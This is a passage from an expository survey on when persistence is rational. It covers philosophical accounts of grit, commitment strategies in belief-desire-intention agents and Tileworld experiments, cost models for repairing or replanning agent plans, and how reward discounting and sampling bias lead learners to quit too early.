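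The earlier example of noisy checks roughly illustrates this. The agent waited until the probability that its plan was good fell below 0.1, which took nine bad results in a row. An observer who gives up on the plan once that probability falls below 0.25 would need only five. Morton and Paul prefer to talk about outright belief and do not work out the details for probabilities.

The student still uses the bad exam result to judge her current ability and change how she studies, and she keeps track of the accumulating evidence. If bad results continue, she eventually lowers her expectations sharply. A higher threshold also makes her slower to react to good news, but Morton and Paul think this does her little harm, because at worst she works harder than she needs to.

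### The limits of the threshold

One objection is that a higher threshold lets people believe what they want to be true. Morton and Paul reply that the usefulness of a belief is never a reason to hold it. Usefulness may only affect how much evidence a person requires, and only when several standards would lead her to the truth equally well. Paul and Morton add in *Believing in Others* (2018) that nobody should give up accuracy to gain an advantage.

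This reply assumes permissivism, the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational conclusion. Morton and Paul think long-term projects are a good example, because statistics about other people don't settle one's own case and one's abilities can improve. Their account is incompatible with the view that evidence always supports exactly one attitude.

Committing to a goal also does not change how someone should interpret the evidence she already has. Morton and Paul imagine an adult who has never run a mile in under ten minutes, despite many attempts, and now resolves to become a world-class runner. Her past times are compelling evidence that she will fail, even by a committed person's standard, so she cannot rationally expect to succeed.

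A higher threshold can also be wrong for people with few resources. A student from a poor family who persists with a course and fails it could lose his funding and have to leave college. His circumstances may also be less predictable, which makes his original estimate of success less reliable. Morton and Paul suggest that people like him may do better to stay highly sensitive to signs of failure, even after committing. They repeat a psychologist's observation about Princeton students who struggled with organic chemistry, a course that matters for entry to medical school. Most white and Asian students readily took advice to drop it and retake it later or elsewhere. Black students more often stayed on, and often received low grades that endangered their chances of admission.

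That is an anecdote, and Morton and Paul call for more research. They still conclude that schools should be wary of teaching perseverance to disadvantaged children based on studies done mostly with better-off children.

Berislav Marušić (2022) argues in *No Grit without Freedom* that a new problem follows from the rule that commitment cannot change how someone reads evidence she has already considered. Under this rule, only evidence she has not considered leaves room for grit, so the less thought she gives a project beforehand, the grittier she may be afterwards.

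The objection is strongest when someone has also thought about future evidence. If a student judges before enrolling that three failed exams would put her chances below one in ten, she can't decide after failing them that the failures matter less because she has enrolled. But most people make few such forecasts. A bad result that nobody anticipated is new evidence, no matter how carefully the student considered the evidence she had when she enrolled.

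Marušić also asks what a committed student should tell a guidance counsellor who has seen the same evidence and thinks she will fail. Paul and Morton describe a similar case, in which the observer thinks the question is settled and the agent thinks it is still open. The student can tell the counsellor that she thinks it is still open, but she can't explain why she requires more evidence than the counsellor does without mentioning that optimism is useful, and she isn't supposed to base her belief on its usefulness.

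### Freedom

Marušić bases his own explanation of grit on a comparison between a graduate student who keeps submitting work to a leading journal and a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine for the jackpot. Their odds are similar, and neither becomes less hopeful after failing, but only the student seems reasonable. Marušić's reason is that her efforts help determine whether she succeeds, whereas the gambler can do nothing after putting in the coin. To the extent that the result is up to her, she should treat rejections as signs of how difficult the task is and respond by trying something different. It would be inflexible to do the same thing again and expect another outcome.

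Morton and Paul criticised an earlier version of this view, in which success is up to someone if she will succeed as long as she keeps trying. A new graduate student doesn't know whether effort will be enough, and her setbacks are evidence about whether it will. Marušić now treats freedom as a matter of degree, which fits the student better, but he accepts that people have to learn partly from the facts how much is up to them. Enough rejections should therefore still lower the student's expectations.

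The comparison with the gambler shows that the threshold leaves out whether an agent can improve its chances between attempts. The student can use a referee's comments to improve her paper, so an old rejection is weaker evidence about the new version, whereas the gambler's next spin is no different from his last. If the student resubmits the paper unchanged, she has little more reason for patience than he has.

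### Hope

In *Hope as a Source of Grit*, Catherine Rioux (2021) argues that people can persevere without expecting to succeed. She imagines two aspiring novelists, Gabriel and Jules, whose manuscripts the same six publishers have rejected. They want success equally and agree that it is unlikely, but Jules gives up, while Gabriel carries on because he has hope. Rioux describes this hope as a desire for success, a belief that it is possible, and a tendency to focus more on how good success would be than on how unlikely it is.

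She explains why both men can be rational with Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which lets people differ in how much weight they give to a small chance of a very good result. In Rioux's example, a novelist who perseveres has a 1/2 chance of ending up very poor, a 1/4 chance of ending up poor and a 1/4 chance of succeeding. Suppose these outcomes are worth 0, 2 and 20 to both men, and that quitting guarantees a job worth 6. The value of persevering is then

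$$0 + r(\tfrac{1}{2})\,(2-0) + r(\tfrac{1}{4})\,(20-2)$$

where $r(p)$ is the weight a person gives to a probability $p$ of doing at least that well. With $r(p)=p$, which is ordinary expected value, persevering is worth 5.5, so Jules should quit. With $r(p)=\sqrt{p}$, which favours long shots, it is worth about 10.4, so Gabriel should continue. A cautious person with $r(p)=p^2$ would value it at only 1.6.

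Morton and Paul had argued against explaining grit by hope. They thought that a hopeful person would need two conflicting attitudes to the same question, one for belief and one for action, and that hope makes most sense when someone has no good alternative. Rioux's account avoids the conflict because Gabriel has only one estimate of his chances, the same as Jules's. On Morton and Paul's account, a persevering person's raised threshold may lead her to give herself better odds than an observer would, whereas on Rioux's, she can accept the observer's odds and continue because she hopes to succeed.

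Rioux presents hope as a supplement to resilient belief, and she sets limits on it. Gabriel must stay alert to evidence that he should reconsider, and his hope becomes unreasonable if it undermines his other goals. If success is improbable enough, quitting is often the better choice even for someone who likes risk.

### Acting against one's own judgment

In *Is Grit Irrational for Akratic Agents?*, Lubomira Radoilska (2023) argues against the exception for people with few resources. She discusses three fictional patients, informed by a psychiatrist's four decades of practice. One is Mr Miller, a retired chief executive who is dependent on alcohol. After six months of successful treatment, he stops his medication to enjoy his retirement party, then drinks, relapses and despairs.

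People like Mr Miller have a record of acting against their own commitments, which Radoilska counts as a scarcity of internal resources. Morton and Paul's exception would then require him to stay alert to signs that he will fail. Radoilska thinks this would make things worse, because he already treats a relapse as proof that he cannot recover, and his despair helps make that true. He also judges himself as though he had failed at something easy. Radoilska borrows an example from Katherine Hawley, in which a driver must cross a frozen lake under fire to escape attackers. Failing to get across wouldn't show that the driver can't drive on an ordinary road.

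Mr Miller does keep up his drinking, by treating each occasion as a separate event with its own excuse. Radoilska calls this "perseverance of the wrong kind".

Fictional cases can illustrate how despair might cause a relapse but can't show that it does, and alcohol dependence is an obvious alternative explanation. Mr Miller also made the opposite error when he stopped his medication against his psychiatrist's advice, convinced that he would have no more trouble. Morton and Paul allow that some goals are worth pursuing even under severe scarcity, but Radoilska's objection shows that this exception depends on what else a person could do. A student who drops organic chemistry can take it again later, but Mr Miller has no comparable alternative to staying sober.

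### Telling persistence from stubbornness

These accounts suggest a practical test of rational persistence, though none of these philosophers states it. A rationally persistent person can name in advance what would change her mind, and she responds when it happens. Naming it in advance, like writing a forecast before the work starts, limits her freedom to reinterpret the evidence later. Morton and Paul allow that once someone's standards are fixed, the evidence may leave her only one rational response.

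Suppose Gabriel decides, before sending out a revised manuscript, to reconsider after ten more rejections. If he gives up after two, having learned nothing else important, he has quit too soon by his own standard. If he reaches ten and simply changes the number to twenty, he is being stubborn, and any new argument he finds for continuing may be a rationalisation of the kind Holton describes. But he committed only to reconsider at ten, not to quit, and he may have good reason to continue if three of the editors asked to see another draft.

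The condition has to be as specific as such a forecast, because "if it becomes hopeless" would let Gabriel continue indefinitely. He also can't foresee everything that might matter. If a publisher tells him after the fourth rejection that another novelist has just published almost the same story, he must reconsider at once under Bratman's exception for obvious cases.

A person who has not said what would make her give up may still be persisting reasonably, because the habits and standards that guide her usually work without her thinking about them. Other people then have to judge her by whether her expectations and methods change as the rejections continue.

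## Plan revision in simulated agents and cost models

Bratman held that a habit of reconsidering plans is reasonable if it works well enough in the long run. Computer scientists have tested particular habits by building them into simulated agents and measuring how much each agent achieves. A more recent mathematical model deals with what an agent should do once it knows part of its plan has broken.

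### Commitment in belief-desire-intention agents

Most of the simulations use belief-desire-intention agents, which draw on Bratman's philosophy. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs, desires and intentions as the agent's information, motivation and deliberation, respectively. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are what it would like to bring about, and intentions are the courses of action it has committed to.

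Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, defined how committed an agent is by when it can drop a goal. A fanatically committed agent keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or never can. An agent with a relativised commitment may also drop the goal when another stated condition holds, for instance when the person who asked for the work no longer wants it.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, distinguished three strategies. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it stops believing that success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps an intention only as long as it remains one of its goals. Rao and Georgeff let agents have only goals they believe they can achieve, so an open-minded agent gives up both when it loses interest and when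 success looks impossible. They write single-minded commitment as

$$\text{INTEND}(A\Diamond\varphi) \rightarrow A\,\big[\,\text{INTEND}(A\Diamond\varphi)\;\,U\;\,(\text{BEL}(\varphi) \lor \lnot\text{BEL}(E\Diamond\varphi))\,\big]$$

where $A$ means "in every possible future", $E$ "in at least one possible future", $\Diamond$ "eventually" and $U$ "until". An agent that intends to bring about $\varphi$ will keep that intention until it believes $\varphi$ is true or stops believing that any future leads to $\varphi$. Blind commitment leaves out the second condition. Open-minded commitment replaces the second BEL with GOAL.

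Suppose a household robot's owner sends it to buy beer, but the only shop has closed down. A blindly committed robot keeps trying to buy beer there. A single-minded robot gives up when it learns of the closure, but if the shop were open, it would bring the beer home even after its owner said she no longer wanted any. An open-minded robot stops in both cases, as long as it drops the goal when its owner does.

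Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent holds an intention forever. A blindly committed agent gives up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so it will eventually believe this, though the belief may be false.

None of the three strategies takes account of probability or cost. A single-minded agent that thinks it has one chance in a thousand still believes success is possible, so it continues even if a much better alternative is available, which is futile continuation by the definition used here. The strategies cover plans that become impossible or pointless, but a setback usually just makes a plan less promising.

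*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) uses a story about a robot called Bobby to show that an agent can abandon its plans too readily or follow them too rigidly. The first version of Bobby drops its current task whenever someone makes a new request, so it finishes nothing. After two software updates, it keeps its commitments but can't reschedule them. When three hours of cleaning make it miss a shopping trip planned for 2 pm, it never goes shopping and nobody gets dinner.

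### Bold and cautious agents

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) measured how much commitment helps an agent in a simplified version of the Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent normally pushes tiles into holes. They removed the tiles, so the agent scored by reaching a hole. Holes appeared and vanished at random. The agent always knew where every hole was, without spending any time on sensing, and always planned a correct route to one hole at a time.

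The experimenters varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed, and how long the agent had to stand still while planning. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the maximum possible score. A bold agent finished its current plan before making another, while a cautious agent stopped to reconsider after every step.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly or planning took a long time, while cautious agents could do better when the world changed fast and planning was quick. But a bold agent that also replanned whenever its target vanished beat more cautious agents at every rate of change tested.

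Suppose, for example, that a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and each round of planning takes two. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units. A cautious agent plans before every step and needs 30. If the hole vanishes after the fourth step, the bold agent wastes six steps walking to an empty square and then has to plan again. An agent that replans as soon as the hole vanishes saves those six steps and plans no more often than the bold agent.

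Reconsidering at fixed intervals works less well, whatever the interval. An agent that reconsiders every five steps spends two units each time checking a plan that is usually still sound, and if its target hole vanishes just after a check, it keeps walking for almost five steps before it notices. Reconsidering more often would help it notice sooner but would also add needless planning. The agent that responds to the vanishing hole avoids both problems, because it reconsiders only when its plan is certain to change.

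This result depends on the agent's perfect knowledge. A vanished hole proves that the current plan has failed, but a failed test or an error message may appear even when the plan is good. An agent that wrongly saw its target as missing on one step in ten would have a 65% chance of at least one false alarm on a ten-step walk, and replanning at each one would make it behave more like the cautious agent. It might do better to combine several reports before replanning, as in Wald's test, but the experiments did not cover this.

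The Tileworld agent also never has to determine whether its plan was bad from the start, because its routes are always correct and a plan can fail only if the world changes. The experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about when to respond to change, but very little about how to interpret poor early results.

### Commitment in a richer world

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a more complicated Tileworld. Her agents had to refuel at a gas station, could carry several tiles at once, and scored more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape, all of which gave them more to deliberate about. She was testing a strategy she had proposed earlier with Bratman and a colleague, in which a committed agent ignores new options that conflict with its existing plans unless an option looks important enough to override those plans.

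Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. More committed agents generally did better, although extra commitment stopped helping beyond some point. The most committed agent beat the least committed one at most rates of change, but the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest or fastest.

The advantage of commitment grew as the world sped up, reached a peak and then shrank. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has plenty of time to consider them, so ignoring them helps little. In a faster world, the agent benefits more from not deliberating, but it can also complete fewer of its tasks, so each good opportunity it ignores is a greater loss.

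### Deciding whether to reconsider

In all these experiments, the designer chose how bold the agent was, and that setting stayed fixed throughout the run. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge instead let the agent decide when to deliberate as it ran. They treated deliberation as one more action the agent could choose. The agent estimates how much deliberating would improve its next action, subtracts a penalty for the time it would take, and deliberates only if the result is positive.

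To apply this in the simplified Tileworld, they used a rough estimate based on how often holes appear. The agent reconsiders when

$$\text{distance to its target} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{average distance to a square}}{\text{expected number of new holes since it last deliberated}}$$

For example, if the average square is ten steps away and two new holes have probably appeared, the agent reconsiders unless its target is less than five steps away. It is therefore more likely to reconsider at the start of a long walk than near the end. This is sensible, because an agent that has almost arrived has few steps left and probably won't find a closer hole.

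Schut and Wooldridge ran this adaptive agent against a bold and a cautious one on a 20-by-20 grid. When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one if the world made fewer than about 28 moves per agent move, and lost to it above that rate. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate. When planning took longer, the cautious agent's performance dropped the most, and the adaptive agent scored about the same as the bold one in far fewer steps.

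The adaptive agent also became less committed as planning became slower. Schut and Wooldridge argue that more can change while the agent is planning, so it is worth replanning sooner. But their Tileworld rule has no separate penalty for the time spent planning. Slow planning affects the decision only by giving more holes time to appear, so the rule may make the agent reconsider too readily when planning takes a long time. The agent was also told in advance how often holes appear, and that rate never changed. An agent on an unfamiliar task would have to estimate it.

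In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons tried to measure how far these agents fall short of the best possible behaviour, which comparing them with one another doesn't show. Their method was to calculate the best action for every possible situation. This soon becomes impossible as the grid grows, because each square may or may not contain a hole. A 5-by-5 grid has about 839 million possible states, and a 10-by-10 grid has about $10^{32}$.

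Simari and Parsons therefore used approximations, such as an agent that considers only the three nearest holes. On a 7-by-7 grid, the best approximation beat the belief-desire-intention agent, even when that agent could plan instantly. On a 20-by-20 grid, the belief-desire-intention agent won, by a wide margin when the world changed slowly. They call their work preliminary, but it supports Bratman's case for relying on habits when the full calculation isn't feasible.

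### Repairing, replanning or abandoning

A Tileworld agent whose target has vanished loses little by making an entirely new plan, since its plans are short and nobody else relies on them. Much of a longer plan may still be usable after part of it fails. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) models an agent that discovers partway through that some steps of its plan won't work. The agent can repair the plan, make a new one, or give up the goal and take an outside option, such as handing the problem to a person. Tewari, the sole author, works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that focuses on AI. The model is theoretical, and Tewari checked its algebra with 1.6 million numerical evaluations but did not test any working agents.

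The agent first has to assess the damage. When a step fails, every later step that depends on it is in doubt too. In a plan of ten steps where each depends on the one before, a failure at the first step puts all ten in doubt, while a failure at the last affects only that step. If each step is equally likely to fail, the average is $(10 + 9 + \dots + 1)/10 = 5.5$ steps. If the plan instead consists of two independent chains of five, the average is $(5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/5 = 3$. For any plan of $n$ steps, the expected number in doubt is

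$$1 + \frac{R}{n}$$

where $R$ is the number of pairs of steps in which one depends on the other, directly or through steps in between. The ten-step chain has 45 such pairs and the two shorter chains have 20 between them.

These figures are upper limits on the real damage, because the agent may find a substitute for the failed step and still be able to use the later ones.

Let $d$ be the share of the remaining steps that are in doubt. The three choices are then worth

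$$U_{\text{repair}} = V - \Delta(d) - c_R(d) - \sigma D_R(d)$$

$$U_{\text{replan}} = V - c_P - \sigma D_P$$

$$U_{\text{abandon}} = W$$

Here $V$ is the value of the best plan still available. Repair costs $c_R(d)$ and leaves a plan that is worse than the best one by $\Delta(d)$, and both amounts grow with the damage. Replanning costs a fixed $c_P$ and is assumed to always find the best plan. $D_R(d)$ and $D_P$ measure how much repair and replanning change the old plan, and $\sigma$ is the penalty per unit of change. The model does not include what the agent has already spent.

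The value of repairing a plan falls as the damage grows, while the value of replanning stays the same. The agent should therefore repair the plan when the damage is below some threshold. Above it, the agent should replan, or abandon the goal if even a new plan is worth less than the best alternative to pursuing it.

In Tewari's illustrative figures, 30 steps remain, the best plan is worth 40 points, and making a fresh one costs 3 points and changes the old plan by 24 units. Repairing a completely broken plan would cost 6 points and leave it 8 points worse than the best. If abandoning the goal is worth 30 points, the thresholds are:

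| Price of each change, $\sigma$ | Repair if damage is below | Above that |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | Replan |
| 0.25 | 65% | Replan |
| 0.5 | 64% | Abandon |

In the last row, a new plan is worth $40 - 3 - 12 = 25$ points, so the agent does better by giving up than by replanning.

The structure of a plan affects how often the agent should repair it. With a threshold of 32%, an agent following the ten-step chain should repair the plan only if one of the last three steps fails. If the plan is instead two chains of five steps, the agent should repair it if any of the last three steps in either chain fails, which covers six of the ten steps. An agent that expects steps to fail can therefore protect its plan by making the parts less dependent on one another.

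Sometimes the agent doesn't know how bad the damage is and must decide whether to find out. Suppose the damage is equally likely to be 10% or 60%, and changing plans carries no penalty. An agent that can't investigate should make a fresh plan. Investigating first is worth about 1.2 points on average, because the agent avoids replanning needlessly when the damage is only 10%. If the damage is either 60% or 90%, the agent should replan in both cases, so measuring it is pointless. Similarly, when the hole vanishes in the Tileworld, the agent needs a new target whatever else it might find out.

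### The price of changing a plan

Other people and agents may have arranged their own work around a plan, and a supervisor may have approved it. $\sigma$ represents the burden that changing the plan then places on them. Researchers call a revision stable if it keeps the new plan close to the old one.

Keeping a repaired plan that is worse than a fresh one is right if changing the plan harms other people enough. In the same example, if half the remaining steps are in doubt, repairing the plan leaves the agent about 2.4 points worse off than replanning but changes the plan by about 20 fewer units. Repair is therefore better overall if each unit of change harms other people by more than about 0.12 points.

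If making a new plan takes no effort and nobody minds changes, the threshold for replanning falls to zero and the agent should replan after every disturbance. Tewari warns that agents are moving in this direction because language models make planning easy, and proposes penalizing an agent for each change by an amount that reflects the burden on others. Bratman's two reasons for planning ahead are to save deliberation and to coordinate with others. Easy planning would weaken only the first.

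This conclusion assumes that a fresh plan is always the best one available. A language model may quickly produce a plan that is worse than the one it replaces, especially if the software around the model has lost what the agent learned earlier by condensing its history. Tewari's appendix includes the possibility that replanning fails, which makes repair more attractive. Constant replanning would therefore be a mistake for an agent whose new plans are unreliable, even if they take no resources to produce and no one else depends on the old plan.

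### Leaving a flawed plan alone

Tewari also considers an agent whose plan drifts further from its circumstances as disruptions accumulate. The plan still works, but less well, and revising it has a fixed cost. The agent should revise the plan only when the mismatch passes a threshold. Tewari calls the range in which the agent should leave the plan alone the inaction band.

Suppose 20 steps remain and revising the plan would lower the agent's score by 3 points. If a flaw in the plan loses 0.1 points per step, leaving it alone loses 2 points in total, so the agent should continue. If the flaw loses 0.2 points per step, the total is 4 points, so the agent should fix it. In the first case, the agent is right to keep a plan it would not choose if it were starting again. Dixit's firm behaves similarly when it stays in a market it would not enter at the current price.

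Frequent disruptions usually make the band wider. When Tewari raised the chance of a disruption in 25 simulated versions of the model, the band widened in 22 of them, probably because a repair is worth less if something else will soon break.

Each repair may also make the plan harder to work with, a problem Tewari calls patch debt. As a result, the agent tolerates only smaller and smaller mismatches, and eventually it should rebuild the plan instead of repairing it. Whether it reaches that point depends on how quickly the debt grows. If the added difficulty levels off at a low enough point, the agent may be right to keep repairing the plan indefinitely. Tewari also assumes that repairs always add to the debt, although a repair that reorganises the plan could reduce it.

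To judge whether an agent should have rebuilt a much-patched plan, an observer would need to know how much effort the patches took at each step and how much a rebuild would have taken.

### Comparison with planning experiments

In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) used a conventional planning program to compare repairing a plan with planning from scratch. Repair preserved more of the old plan and could also produce a new plan more efficiently. According to Tewari's report of their figures, in one set of problems repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66%. The advantage of repair grew with problem size. This fits the model if the computation needed for repair depends mainly on the damaged part of the plan, and that needed for replanning depends mainly on the whole plan. However, Tewari cites an earlier proof by Nebel and Koehler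 that, in the worst case, reusing a plan takes as much computation as starting again.

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of revising travel itineraries after a flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable. The first used a language model to extract the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver to build a whole new itinerary. The second used a conventional repair program, with no language model, that changed the affected part of the itinerary and then more of it if that failed. The third used a language model to edit the itinerary directly.

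The table compares the repair program with the most successful replanner, which used Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the 500 single disruptions, 125 made the trip impossible, and the correct response was to report this. All 200 cases with several simultaneous disruptions had a solution. The last two columns cover only successful revisions.

| Disruptions | Method | Correct outcomes | Average changes | Itinerary preserved |
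|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Replanning | 485 of 500 | 6.6 | 65% |
| Single | Repair | 484 of 500 | 1.0 | 93% |
| Several at once | Replanning | 186 of 200 | 9.1 | 57% |
| Several at once | Repair | 178 of 200 | 2.2 | 87% |

These results broadly match Tewari's model. After a single disruption, the two methods did equally well, but repair left far more of the trip intact. Replanning did better than repair only when several disruptions happened at once and the strongest model was used. With the other two models, replanning succeeded in 171 and 168 of the 200 cases, fewer than the repair program.

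However, the match is weak evidence for the model because Tewari placed the results on a diagram by judgment and did not fit any numbers to them. The repair program also ran out of time in 12 cases, which is more than the lead of eight, so a longer time limit might have removed that lead. Yuan and colleagues add that the groups of cases used different itineraries that were not matched for difficulty, and that the methods differed in more than how much of the plan they revised. The replanner never tried to stay close to the old itinerary, and one that did might have made fewer changes.

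The benchmark can still show how the cost of changes affects the choice between repair and replanning. Suppose a valid itinerary is worth \$2,000 to the traveller and a failed revision is worth nothing. After several disruptions, replanning succeeded 4 percentage points more often than repair, a gain averaging \$80 per case, but it also made about 6.4 more changes per case. Leaving aside computing costs, repair is therefore the better choice if each change costs the traveller more than about \$12 in fees and trouble.

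The 125 impossible trips test whether a system stops when it should. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the replanner fixed 338 of the 375 trips that could be saved but identified only 85 of the impossible ones. The direct editor, using the same model, fixed 318 and identified all 125 impossible trips, so it was right more often overall. In every impossible trip, the traveller required a hotel that could no longer be booked. As in the Tileworld, the system had exact information about what had gone wrong, which an agent looking at a failed test often lacks.

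## Why noisy and short-sighted reward teaches early quitting

The planners in those experiments followed rules that a designer had written. A language-model agent learns many of its habits in training, where an algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely and other actions less likely. Training can teach an agent to quit too early if the reward gives too little weight to late results, if the learner stops trying options after unlucky results, or if the algorithm attributes a failure to the wrong steps.

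### Rewards that come too late

Discounting can make an agent refuse a plan that pays off overall, as with the five-step plan described earlier. Now take a plan that costs 1 point at each of ten steps and then pays 20, for a total of 10. Its value at the start is

$$V = -(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^9) + 20\gamma^{10}$$

This turns negative when γ falls below about 0.89. For the five-step plan, the limit was about 0.81.

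A discount factor that causes no problems on short tasks can make an agent reject long ones. If a plan gives a reward of −1 on each of twenty steps and then a reward of 40, its discounted value is negative when the discount factor is below about 0.94. With a hundred such steps and a final reward of 200, the threshold is about 0.988.

Discounting also makes the agent quit early in the plan. With γ = 0.8, the ten-step plan has a negative value while eight or more steps remain and a positive value after that. The agent would quit at any of the first three decisions, but it would finish the plan if someone else completed the first three steps.

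Many methods for training language-model agents don't discount rewards. In the set-up that *Self-Credit* (2026) describes, a rollout earns a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, which counts equally for every token the model wrote. But limiting the length of rollouts can have a similar effect to discounting. If training cuts each rollout off after eight steps, the ten-step plan loses 8 points and never reaches its reward.

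At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent which always takes the action with the best immediate score can lose an arbitrarily large amount. If the score ranks quitting above continuing in some situation, then for any number $M$ and any task length of at least two steps, there is an environment in which this agent earns 0 and the best policy earns at least $M$. In the environment the paper constructs, neither action gives an immediate reward, but continuing leads to a later reward of $M$ and quitting leads to none. The score doesn't include that later reward, so the agent quits no matter how large $M$ is.

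Considering several candidate plans at once doesn't solve the problem if the same score ranks them, because enough decoys with higher scores will crowd out the good plan at the first step. Looking one step further ahead does solve this example, but the payoff can lie beyond any fixed lookahead. If the agent looks $k$ steps ahead in a task of $H$ steps, and no single reward is larger than $R_{\max}$, its loss in the worst case is at least

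$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. An agent that looks 4 steps ahead in a task of 101 steps can therefore miss 20 of the largest rewards.

These results concern worst cases, where the environment is chosen so that following the score leads to the wrong action. A score that already reflected later rewards would lead to the right one. To see how often the problem arises in practice, Wang and colleagues had language models answer questions by moving step by step through a graph of facts. Some moves were traps, with a high immediate score but a poor outcome. Models that chose one step at a time took a trap at the first step 56% of the time and recovered from only 5% of first errors. With a short lookahead, they took a trap at the first step 24% of the time and recovered from 22% of first errors.

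Wang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning cannot replace planning, but a language model can think about later consequences before it acts. In a simulated household, an agent trained with reinforcement learning that reasoned before acting completed 77.4% of its tasks, compared with 77.8% for their own lookahead method. This suggests that training can teach an agent to consider long-term value at each step, as long as the training reward accounts for it.

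### Bad luck that nobody corrects

A learner that underestimates an option stops trying it and never discovers the mistake, whereas one that overestimates an option keeps trying it and does. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

Suppose a plan pays +3 with probability 0.4 and −1 otherwise, so that it gains 0.6 per step on average. A learner starts with a total of 0 and quits for good if its total falls to −1. Let $q$ be the probability that the total ever falls one point below its current level. With probability 0.6, this happens on the next step. With probability 0.4, the total rises by three points instead, and must then fall four points, one at a time. Each of those falls also has probability $q$, so

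$$q = 0.6 + 0.4q^4$$

The equation's two solutions between 0 and 1 are about 0.69 and 1. The smaller one applies, because the total tends to rise over time and some learners never fall below their starting point. The learner abandons this good plan about 69% of the time. If it quits only when its total reaches −5, the total has to fall by 1 point on five separate occasions, which has probability $q^5$, or about 16%. A plan that gave a reward of exactly 0.6 at every step would have the same average, and the learner would never drop it.

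Quitting at −1 is premature even for a learner that hasn't been given the odds. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to this plan and a bad one, which pays +3 only 20% of the time and so loses 0.2 per step on average. After one loss, the probability that it has the good plan is 43%, and the expected reward on the next step is still positive, at 0.14.

Patience also keeps the learner on a bad plan for longer. It eventually drops the plan under either rule, but after an average of 5 steps if it quits at −1 and 25 steps if it quits at −5. Denrell and March found the same trade-off more generally. Learners that adapt slowly or imprecisely, or that remember less reliably, are more willing to try risky and new options, but they are also more likely to persist with poor ones.

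The effect also occurs when the learner only tries an option less often after a bad start, rather than quitting completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option's payoffs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. The learner's final average payoff has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time.

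The bias arises because later results dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two results average +1, ten further results bring the expected final average down to 1/6. If they average −1, a single further result raises it only to −2/3. The bias grows in proportion to the noise, so with a standard deviation of 5 it is −0.705. Denrell proves that an average is too low for any payoff distribution if the learner always takes more samples after a better start. Giving extra weight to recent results doesn't remove the bias.

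Denrell also looks at Bayesian learners, which take the number of samples into account. Each learner faces an option whose true mean is drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and uses that curve as its prior. The learners' beliefs are correct on average, but most learners still end up believing that their option's mean is negative (53.4% of them in his simulations with little noise, and 57.7% with more). The average is still correct because the negative beliefs rest on fewer samples and so tend to be less extreme than the positive ones.

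A Bayesian learner that quits because its estimate is low has reasoned correctly from its evidence. It quits too early only if it ignores what it could learn from another attempt, as the myopic agent in the bandit model does.

### When noise favours quitting

Noise alone need not make a learner quit too often. If the learner tries every plan a fixed number of times before deciding, its estimates are correct on average. Noise will make it drop some good plans and keep some bad ones, but won't bias it towards either error.

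Quitting after a first loss makes a learner undervalue the plan that pays +3 or −1, on average. If the learner always tries the plan twice, its estimates average 0.6, the plan's true value. If it tries again only after a win, its estimates average only 0.12, because six times in ten it stops with an estimate of −1, and otherwise its two results average 1.8.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, derive a general formula. If $\hat\mu$ is the learner's average for an option and $N$ is the number of times it tries it, then

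$$\text{bias} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{E[N]}$$

The covariance is positive when higher averages go with more attempts, and the learner then underestimates the option. Other habits lead it to overestimate. If a method works on 20% of attempts and a learner keeps trying until its first success, dividing successes by attempts will give 40% on average. Similarly, a coding agent that runs extra checks whenever the first ones look bad may become too optimistic about its plan.

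Noise also favours quitting when the plan's rewards are noisier than the alternative's. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, study a simple learner that usually takes the option with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random. One option always pays 0, and the other pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both pay 0 on average, but the probability that the learner chooses the safe one approaches 1 over time. While the risky option's total is positive, the learner keeps choosing it, so the total changes quickly and can soon turn negative. Once it is negative, the learner tries the option only in its random picks, which become rarer, so the total stays negative for a long time.

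The tendency is weaker when both options are noisy. If the risky option is better, the learner eventually finds this out, but in the simulations it first favoured the safe option for a long time. The bias disappears if the learner assumes that rarely tried options may be better than their results so far suggest, as many exploration algorithms do.

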